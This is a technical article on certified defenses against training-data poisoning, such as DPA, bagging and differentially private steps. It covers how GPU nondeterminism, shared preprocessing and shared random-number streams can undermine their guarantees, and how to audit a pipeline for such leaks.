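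A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads. In some operations each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second cause. Software libraries often choose among several implementations of the same operation partly by timing them, and a different choice adds the numbers in a different order.

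Data loading can also vary between runs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a project to train a language model that outsiders can check step by step, had to replace the usual data loader because changing the number of parallel workers changes the order of the batches. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a simpler approach for small medical image datasets. It loads the data in a single thread, reseeds the random distortions at every pass, and compares hashes of the final weights to confirm that two runs match.

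Moving to another type of processor adds more differences. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from reproducibility (the same bits on different hardware).

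Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps in a 4-bit number format on both AMD and NVIDIA processors. The runs used the same starting weights and data, but their training losses differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on source code, and the largest differences were 13% and 20%.

### How training magnifies a rounding error

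These differences start out tiny, but training makes them grow. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10 for each possible source of variation, holding everything else fixed. They then measured how often two copies predicted different classes for the same test image:

| What differed between the copies | Test predictions that differed |
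|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 10.6% |
| Only the rounding in cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library | 10.5% |
| One starting weight, changed by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% |
| All of the usual sources together | 10.7% |

In one run, a single weight was changed by about 0.0000000005. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data and by 10.42 points after the third. At the end the two networks had almost the same accuracy, 90.12% and 90.0%, so comparing accuracies would not have shown that they were different models.

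Linear models were an exception. Changing one bit of a linear model's starting weights altered none of its test predictions, but even a network with one hidden layer was unstable. The small classifiers that SS-DPA trains on SimCLR features are linear, so they should be stable too. But the SimCLR encoder is a deep network, and noise in its training changes the input to every classifier.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, found less disagreement between runs than Summers and Dinneen did, which may be because they used a different network and training schedule. They gave five runs the same starting weights, batch order and distorted images. On CPUs, the five networks made identical predictions. On GPUs, the weights diverged within 100 steps and 3.7% of the predictions differed. Both groups trained on full datasets, and classifiers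 trained on 200 images may well be less stable.

This instability also matters for shared steps such as normalization. Inserting a few images shifts the dataset average only slightly, but by far more than a one-bit change. Each classifier could then change as many predictions as if the defender had retrained it with a new seed, so a small shift does not imply that few votes will change.

### Fixed noise and fresh noise

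Noise in training does not by itself invalidate a certificate. Let ω_i stand for everything besides the training data that affects the i-th base classifier, such as its random numbers and the order in which GPU threads finish. The classifier's prediction is then

$$f_i(x) = f(P_i,\, \omega_i,\, x)$$

Suppose that the training data have no influence on the noise, and hold one outcome ω of all the noise fixed. Training is now an ordinary deterministic function of the shard, so the DPA theorem applies. For every poisoned set U,

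$$|T \ominus U| \le \bar\rho_\omega(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; g_\omega(U, x) = g_\omega(T, x)$$

where g_ω is the ensemble's prediction and ρ̄_ω(x) is the radius from the vote counts in that run. The same argument works for every ω, including one the attacker knows in advance, so the noise alone gives the attacker nothing. The defender can train once on a nondeterministic GPU, count the votes and report the radius. If the attacker had changed up to that many samples, the same run with the same noise would have returned the same class.

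The theorem also limits what an attacker can achieve on average. If the attacker commits to a poisoned set with r changes before the noise occurs, the attack can change the prediction only in runs where the radius is below r, so

$$\Pr_\omega\big[g_\omega(U,x) \neq g_\omega(T,x)\big] \;\le\; \Pr_\omega\big[\bar\rho_\omega(x) < r\big]$$

If 3% of training runs on the clean data gave a test image a radius below 10, ten insertions could raise the chance of a wrong prediction by at most three percentage points.

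A promise about a fresh retraining is stronger. Suppose the defender publishes a prediction today, retrains next month on data that an attacker may have poisoned in the meantime, and wants the prediction to stay the same. The noise will be different, so classifiers on clean shards may change their votes too. If 2% of the 250 votes change for this reason, that makes five votes. In the worst case all five move from "cat" to "dog", and the 150-to-100 vote becomes 145 to 105. An attacker can then switch only 20 more votes without changing the result, so the radius falls from 25 to 20. In general, if m classifiers on clean shards change their votes, the radius is

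$$\bar\rho(x) - m$$

The number m is random. If each classifier independently has a 2% chance of changing its vote, more than 12 votes will change in about one of every 560 retrainings. A defender who accepts that risk would report a radius of 13. At the 3.7% that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured on GPUs, about nine votes would change on average, which would leave a radius of 16. At the 10.5% in the experiments of Summers and Dinneen, about 26 would change and no radius would remain. These rates are averages over many test images, and the rate for one ambiguous image could be much higher. The defender can estimate it by retraining the ensemble a few times and comparing the votes on that image.

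Subtracting m is cautious, since noise can move votes in either direction. If each vote has a 2% chance of switching, about three of the 150 "cat" votes would move to "dog" and two of the 100 "dog" votes would move to "cat", leaving 149 to 101. Summers and Dinneen also found that averaging the outputs of several networks cancels much of the noise. Single networks disagreed with each other on 10.7% of the test images, while two averages, each over 20 networks, disagreed on 2.0%.

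If a project trains a model once and then deploys it, the relevant guarantee is the one for fixed noise. Deterministic training is still useful because an auditor can repeat it and check the vote counts exactly.

### One stream of random numbers for all the shards

The argument about fixed noise fails if one shard's data can change the noise used to train another shard's classifier. This can easily happen when the code sets a seed once at the start and then trains the classifiers one after another. A random number generator produces a fixed sequence for each seed, and every draw moves it one step along. Shuffling or distorting a larger shard takes more draws, so training on the next shard starts later in the sequence.

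Suppose the sequence begins 17, 4, 92, 35, 61, 8, 73, 20, and that training uses one number per sample. Three shards have three, two and two samples:

| Training set | Shard 1 | Shard 2 | Shard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17, 4, 92 | 35, 61 | 8, 73 |
| One sample inserted into shard 1 | 17, 4, 92, 35 | 61, 8 | 73, 20 |
| One sample inserted into shard 3 | 17, 4, 92 | 35, 61 | 8, 73, 20 |

Inserting a sample into the first shard changes the random numbers used to train on every later shard, even though the data in those shards are the same. With 250 shards, an insertion into shard j can change 251 − j classifiers. An attacker who knows the hash function can adjust a pixel or two until the poisoned image lands in shard 1, so a single insertion can change all k classifiers and every certified radius is zero. Label flips don't change the number of samples in any shard, so the guarantee of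 SS-DPA still holds.

This leak doesn't let an attacker choose how the later classifiers vote, but it does let the attacker retrain them with new random numbers. If each classifier switches between "cat" and "dog" with a probability of 10%, close to the rate Summers and Dinneen measured, a rough calculation suggests that one insertion would overturn the 150-to-100 vote about once in 100,000 tries, and a vote of 130 to 120 about once in six. As with sorted shards, the attacker could make these tries in private. A brief search found no report of this leak in published partition-aggregation code.

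Levine and Feizi avoid the problem by reseeding at the start of each shard. In its documentation page *megatron datasets*, NVIDIA recommends that custom datasets use a private random number generator, and warns that reseeding the global one can interfere with models that run on several processors. Donaghy and colleagues use a more thorough fix, a counter-based generator. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, with no running state, so an extra draw in one place does not affect any other. For an ensemble, the seed would have to include the shard's index.

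Donaghy and colleagues also avoid Python's built-in hash for text, which gives different values each time the program starts. A defender who used it to assign emails to shards would get a different split in every run.

Reproducible training can still let one inserted document affect many shards. *OPEN-1B* uses one random sequence to decide which source supplies the next document, joins the documents into a single stream, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. An inserted document would shift the boundaries of later windows. This shift is fine when training one model, and anyone with the data can still repeat every step. But if a defender cut the stream first and then distributed the windows among the shards, one insertion could change almost every shard.

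### Shared batches and schedules

Defenders who train or run many small classifiers may process several at once to save time, which can also connect the shards. Rhyner and colleagues tested a language model in PyTorch's deterministic mode, in which repeating a run gave identical results. When they asked 32 questions in batches of four instead of one at a time, three answers changed. Splitting the same batches across four GPUs changed seven. The questions in a batch didn't affect each other's content, but a different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added.

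In an ensemble, the same thing could happen if the code mixes samples from different shards in one batch. An inserted sample changes how the other samples are grouped into batches, and training could magnify the resulting change in rounding. Batch normalization would link the shards much more strongly because it rescales each sample's values using the batch average, so the poisoned sample would directly alter the values of the others.

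Scheduling can create a subtler dependence between shards. If a cluster has two types of GPU and assigns each shard to the next free one, a poisoned sample that slows training on shard 1 may send shard 2 to the other type, where rounding differs. A library that times several implementations and picks the fastest could also choose differently while another shard is running on the same machine. An attacker would have little control over these effects, but they break the assumption that the noise is independent of the data. The defender can assign each shard to a fixed type of GPU, turn off automatic tuning, and train only one shard at a time on each GPU.

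### What determinism costs

Fixing the order of additions makes training slower. In early measurements, Summers and Dinneen found that switching off cuDNN's nondeterminism slowed training by about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness In Neural Network Training*, reported overheads of up to 746%, 241% and 196% on different GPU types, and the overhead varied widely between networks.

Recent methods often slow training much less. For one network, *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* reports about 1% extra training time after replacing one nondeterministic operation, compared with 20–30% for PyTorch's global deterministic mode. Rhyner and colleagues cite a 2% overhead for deterministic training with Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for large language models. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), operations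 rewritten to add in a fixed order lose about 20% of their matrix multiplication speed, and the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, is deterministic end to end.

Users often have to find the right settings themselves. The instructions for training a small language model in vLLM's *Reproducibility* require users to uninstall a fast attention library, turn on a deterministic mode, and use a fixed method for combining results from several GPUs.

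Getting the same bits on different hardware is harder. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every device. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train *OPEN-1B*, which ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than an optimized PyTorch version. CertiSum instead checks whether the processor's fast sum was exact, since an exact sum doesn't depend on the order of the additions. It recomputes only the sums that failed the check or weren't checked. This made training 11.8% to 60.5% slower at the larger input sizes, and 200 training steps gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA hardware.

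DPA usually needs much less than this. Each base classifier is small enough to train on one GPU, and determinism on one type of machine is enough for the theorem. A 30% overhead would add about 45 minutes to the two and a half hours it takes to train 250 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Very small networks could also be trained on CPUs, where Bhojanapalli and colleagues obtained identical predictions.

### Bagging, a guarantee that allows random training

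Bagging trains each classifier on an independently drawn random sample of the dataset and takes a vote. In 2020, around the time DPA appeared, Jia, Cao and Gong proved a guarantee against poisoning for bagging that accounts for this randomness. Wang and Feizi point out that the training algorithm may also be random, but that the guarantee is probabilistic.

Levine and Feizi describe the reasoning for a close variant in which each classifier gets s different samples out of m. Let p_c be the probability that a classifier trained in this way predicts class c, over both the random choice of samples and the noise in training. If an attacker flips r labels, a classifier's training set contains at least one of them with probability

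$$q = 1 - \binom{m-r}{s}\Big/\binom{m}{s}$$

Classifiers trained without a flipped label predict each class with the same probability as before the attack. The attack can therefore lower the winning class's probability by at most q and raise a rival's by at most q, so the prediction stands as long as their gap is more than 2q. Sorting and seeding are unnecessary because the guarantee is about probabilities, not a particular run.

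For a dataset the size of MNIST, with 50 labels per classifier and 200 flipped labels, q is 0.154. If the defender splits the labels into disjoint shards of 50 instead, the attacker can reach at most 16.7% of the classifiers, only slightly more. The disadvantage of bagging is that the defender cannot compute p_c exactly. The defender has to estimate it by training a limited number of classifiers, and must allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong.

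If 150 of 250 randomly trained classifiers vote "cat" and 100 vote "dog", the defender can say with 99.9% confidence only that the probability of "cat" is at least about 50%, which is too low to certify a single label flip. DPA would certify 25 flips with the same vote. With 1,000 classifiers trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images each and the same proportions of votes, the lower limit would rise to about 55%, and the defender could certify about a dozen flips. Levine and Feizi note that their median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were larger than those of Jia, Cao and Gong.

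Each classifier's training sample must also be small. Bagging done only for accuracy often gives each classifier at least half of the data, so one poisoned example would reach about half of the ensemble or more. Shared steps such as dataset-wide normalization also invalidate the guarantee.

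## Testing a pipeline for leaks and bounding those that remain

Shared steps often sit in code that people don't think of as part of the defense, such as a data loader or a line that rescales images. Defenders can look for these steps by reading the code, which can show that every base classifier depends only on its own shard and on trusted data. They can also rerun the code on slightly different data, which can't show this but catches dependencies that a reader overlooks.

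### Tracing inputs and retraining

An auditor can trace a pipeline by starting with one finished base classifier and listing everything its training and prediction code read, including constants, vocabularies, pretrained weights, random seeds and configuration files. For each item, the auditor finds the program that wrote it and what that program read, and continues back to the raw data. An item is safe if it comes only from the classifier's own shard, trusted data, or decisions made without looking at the data. Everything else is a shared step. Configuration files need special care because a learning rate of 0.01 looks the same whether it came from a textbook or from a search over all the shards.

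The retraining test then checks the trace:

1. Run the whole pipeline twice on the same raw data, and delete all cached files before each run. If any model differs between the runs, make the training deterministic first, because a later mismatch could otherwise be noise.
2. Insert one sample into the raw data, use the hash function to work out its shard, and run everything again, including deduplication, tokenizer fitting and tuning.
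3. Compare all the models bit for bit. Only the model for the new sample's shard may differ.
4. Repeat with a deletion and with an altered sample, which may change two models. Under the label-flip model, flip one label instead.

The comparison in step 3 should include every file that the prediction code loads, since a new normalization constant can change a vote even if the weights stay the same. Deleting the caches matters because a pipeline that reuses a tokenizer cached from an earlier run would pass the test and still leak.

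With 250 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each run takes about two and a half hours on one GPU. A faster version of the test stops before training and compares the prepared shards, seeds and settings. It misses leaks inside the training loop, such as a random number stream shared by all the shards. Training each classifier for one pass through its data would expose most of those leaks.

### What a failure or a pass proves

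If the two runs in step 1 matched, a single insertion that changes the model for an untouched shard shows that the isolation condition fails. It also gives a lower bound on the reach. For example, if inserting a sample into shard 3 changes that shard's model and seven others, the reach is at least 8, so dividing a vote radius of 25 by the reach and rounding down gives at most 3. The failure doesn't prove that an attack on the vote would work.

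A pass proves much less, because the reach depends on the worst sample an attacker could insert. If one in 1,000 possible samples triggers a leak, 100 random insertions would all miss it about 90% of the time. Testing 3,000 insertions would take about ten months on one processor. If all of them passed, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 samples triggers a leak, and an attacker needs to find only one such sample.

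Insertions that target a particular kind of leak are far more informative than random ones:

| Insertion | Leak it can expose |
|---|---|
| A completely white image | Normalization constants computed from all the images |
| An image that sorts into the middle of the dataset | Shard assignment by sorted rank |
| A sample that hashes to shard 1 | One stream of random numbers for all the shards |
| A document that repeats a rare string 100,000 times | A tokenizer fitted on the full corpus |
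| The bare template behind many similar documents | Removal of near-duplicates before the split |
| 125 samples that all hash to one shard | A shared step that changes only after many insertions, such as resizing to the most common size |

These insertions find only the leaks that the tester has thought of, so a certificate still has to rest on the trace.

### Shared steps in published defenses

Published defenses mostly share only what their attacker models allow, but some papers leave a step unexplained. For Finite Aggregation, for example, Wang and colleagues took the hash function, sorting, fixed seeds and training settings from DPA, but they do not state in the main text where the normalization constants come from. Computing the constants from each classifier's own training set would be safe, since that set contains exactly the parts whose samples may affect the classifier, but computing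 them from the whole dataset would not.

Run-Off Election inherits whatever shared steps its underlying ensemble has.

For ST-GPA, Gosch and colleagues took learning rates and training times from earlier work and left their validation set unused. For each classifier, they kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest loss on a held-out half of its own shard. These choices keep the shards isolated. But they chose the number of shards and the settings for pseudo-labels and added edges by comparing results. On Cora-ML, for example, adding between 50 and 200 pseudo-labels per class worked well, so they used 50 for every dataset. That number came from outside data for the other graphs but depends on all the shards of Cora-ML, although a few flipped labels would probably not have changed it. The best number of added edges varied a lot between graphs, and they set it separately for each one.

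Gosch and colleagues also keep only the largest connected component of each graph, which is the largest group of nodes linked by edges. This is standard practice and harmless under label flips, but an attacker who can change edges can influence this shared step. If 40 papers in a citation graph connect to the rest through a single edge, deleting that edge removes all 40 from the dataset. In the edge certificate, every classifier trains on all the labels, so all 800 classifiers lose any training labels those papers had. The certificate therefore covers edits made to the graph after this step, but not edits to the raw data.

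*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detectors, leaves more details unstated. Developers often label training files by running antivirus engines on them. The attack in the study changes a few bytes in a file so that the engines mislabel it, then adds variants of it to the training data. With labels from 13 engines and poison equal to 0.06% of the training data for each target, detectors misclassified 92.08% of the 60 target files on average. With DPA and five shards, the average was still 86.38%.

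That result doesn't contradict DPA's theorem, because five shards can certify at most two changes, and 0.06% of even 10,000 files is six. Yang and colleagues report no certified radius. It is also unclear what the 86.38% measures. They describe it as an average over five subsets after the ensemble, but a vote gives only one answer per file.

The experiment applied DPA to the features that each of eight detectors uses. Some features, such as raw bytes, depend only on the file. But if a detector learned its features from all the training files, DPA's five classifiers would share a poisoned encoder. The description of the experiment omits which data any learned features came from and how files were assigned to shards.

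Labels that come from antivirus engines also need tracing, because these engines compare files with a database of patterns from known malware. If a submitted file led a vendor to add a pattern, the labels of similar files could change in shards that the attacker never touched. The attack doesn't rely on this, but a certificate for such a pipeline would have to rule it out.

| Defense | Attacker model | Shared steps | Do they fit the model? |
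|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Insertions and deletions | None known; normalization constants come from each shard | Yes |
| SS-DPA | Label flips | Encoder trained on all images; shards assigned by sorted rank | Yes |
| Finite Aggregation | Insertions and deletions | Source of normalization constants unstated | Yes, if they come from each classifier's own data |
| Run-Off Election | That of the underlying ensemble | Those of the underlying ensemble | Depends on the ensemble |
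| ST-GPA, label certificate | Label flips | All node features and edges; settings chosen from results | Features and edges do; settings only if chosen on other graphs |
| ST-GPA, edge certificate | Inserted and deleted edges | All node features and labels; largest connected component; settings chosen from results | Features and labels do; the component step doesn't if the attacker edits the raw graph; settings only if chosen on other graphs |
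| Ghitu and Wicker's language model ensembles | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Pretrained weights and tokenizer | Yes, if the pretrained model is trusted |
| DPA as tested by Yang and colleagues | Inserted files with false labels | Possibly learned features; their training data unstated | Unclear |

Gosch and colleagues point out a similar limit in PGNNCert, an earlier partition defense for graphs. PGNNCert puts every node in every partition, so its guarantee against changed node features holds only for classifying whole graphs, not single nodes.

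### Adding noise to a shared step

If a shared step is too useful to remove, the defender can make it differentially private by adding random noise. The certificate then becomes probabilistic. If the step is ε-differentially private for one insertion or deletion, applying the definition r times shows that r such changes can make any set of outputs at most e^(rε) times as likely.

The DPA theorem applies to each output of the step separately, as it did to each outcome of the training noise. Let c be the class that the ensemble normally returns for x. An attack with r changes can succeed only if the step produces an output for which the ensemble trained on clean data returns another class or has a vote radius below r. If β_r is the probability of such an output on clean data, then for every poisoned set U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ r,

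$$\Pr\big[g(U,x) \neq c\big] \;\le\; e^{r\varepsilon}\,\beta_r$$

If ε is 0.1 and only 0.1% of runs on clean data give a bad output for r = 10, then ten poisoned samples can raise the chance of a different prediction to at most 0.27%. With ε = 1, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound is useless.

Making a few normalization constants differentially private barely changes them. For the six statistics of CIFAR-10, the code can sum each statistic over the images, add Laplace noise, and divide by a fixed 50,000. One image changes each sum by at most 1, so a total ε of 0.1 requires noise with a scale of 60 per sum, or 0.0012 per constant, which is about a third of one step on the 256-step brightness scale. Rounding is still better here because its guarantee is certain. For the 3,072 means of individual pixels, where rounding fails, the same method would need noise with a scale of 0.61 on values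 between 0 and 1, which would make them useless. An encoder trained with an ε this small would probably be poor too.

The attacker must also not know the noise when choosing the poison. If the seed is already public, an attacker could compute the step's output for many candidate samples and pick the most damaging one. The defender should draw the seed after collecting the data, and can publish it later for auditors. The retraining test has to reuse one stored output of the private step, because that output depends on the data by design. Estimating β_r takes a lot of compute, since showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 ensembles without a single failure.

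*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* has a theorem that combines DPA with a private mechanism in a different way. It treats DPA as if it picked one of its k classifiers at random. After r changes to the training set, the pick lands on a changed classifier with a probability of at most r/k. The other mechanism has a privacy profile δ_b(ε), the smallest δ that is valid for each ε. The profile of the combination is

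$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{r}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{r}{k}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

In the paper, the private mechanism is the random noise on the test input. The same formula holds for a shared training step, with δ_b as that step's profile for r changes, because the random pick doesn't depend on the step's noise.

The prediction is the class with the highest probability over both the noise and the pick. If the top class has a probability of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂, the prediction is certified when

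$$\max_\varepsilon\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_\varepsilon\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1$$

For a vote of 150 to 100, p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.4. Without a shared step, δ is r/250 at ε = 0, and the condition holds for up to 24 changes, one fewer than DPA certifies with its tie rule. With a private shared step and ten changes, the condition holds while ε is below about 0.011 per change. Making normalization constants this private would add noise with a scale of about 0.011, or three brightness steps, which a classifier could probably tolerate. But the probabilities are averages over the noise, so the defender has to train many ensembles and return their most common vote.

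### Guarantees that follow the whole training run

Some certificates analyse the training run itself and need no disjoint shards. They can still fail to cover earlier steps, such as shared preprocessing, because each proof starts with the dataset that the training run receives.

The same paper certifies models trained with DP-SGD by applying the condition above to the privacy profile of the whole training run. It considers every way to divide r changes into insertions and deletions (11 cases for ten changes), which gives a tighter result than a single bound covering all cases. It also points out that an earlier certificate by Liu and colleagues ignored how the influence on each training step grows with the number of poisoned samples. Estimating the probabilities again requires training many models.

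If the code normalizes the images with dataset-wide constants before DP-SGD, one insertion changes all 50,000 images that DP-SGD receives. The proof covers r changed records, so it doesn't apply. Debenedetti and colleagues exploited the same gap to attack pipelines that deduplicate data before private training. The paper's method combines the privacy profiles of separate mechanisms, so a defender could make the normalization private and add its profile to the total.

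Rose and Oprea randomize the data instead of the training. Their method draws a random subsample, adds noise to its features and labels, and passes the result to any learning algorithm. To certify a prediction, they group the possible subsamples by how many poisoned samples they contain and bound how much each group can differ from its clean version. With 10 poisoned images among 50,000 and subsamples of 200 draws, about 96% of subsamples contain no poison. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can replace samples but not insert or delete them.

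The proof makes no assumptions about the learning algorithm, so the guarantee still holds if the algorithm computes averages, fits a tokenizer or tunes its settings on the noisy subsample. The proof does not cover these steps if they run on the raw data before the draw. Moving normalization code from before the draw to after it therefore restores the certificate.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the trained weights instead. At each training step, the method computes a region that contains every set of weights an attacker could have produced. Suppose a model has a single weight, and each step subtracts from it 0.1 times the average gradient of ten samples, with each gradient limited to between −1 and 1. One poisoned sample can shift the average by at most 0.2, and so the weight by at most 0.02. At the next step, the method must cover every weight in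 that interval, because the gradients of clean samples also depend on the weight. The interval therefore tends to widen during training. If it ends at 0.3 to 0.7 and the model predicts "cat" for any positive weight, the "cat" prediction is certified.

The method covers samples that an attacker adds, removes or alters within set limits, and it assumes that the attacker knows the starting weights, the data and the settings. It certifies a given model and training procedure, so the proof again excludes any preprocessing that runs earlier. The defender can still account for some shared steps by translating their effects into changes the method covers. For example, deduplication that may delete up to 12 samples counts as 12 removals, and a shift in the normalization constants counts as a small change to every sample.

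Sosnin and colleagues call their method complementary to voting, and the two could be combined to limit the effect of a leak. Suppose that 15 poisoned images can shift the shared constants only slightly, and that the method is used to prove that no such shift changes the votes of 240 of the 250 classifiers. Then at most ten votes could change because of the constants, and at most 15 because of poisoned images in the classifiers' own shards. A vote radius of 25 just covers both, so the certified radius is 15 instead of zero.

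This may not work for deep networks, because training can magnify a tiny change into different predictions, as Summers and Dinneen found. If a shift in the constants can change votes in this way, no method can certify those votes, because a valid bound must cover every possible outcome. Linear classifiers on fixed features are better candidates because they are much more stable.
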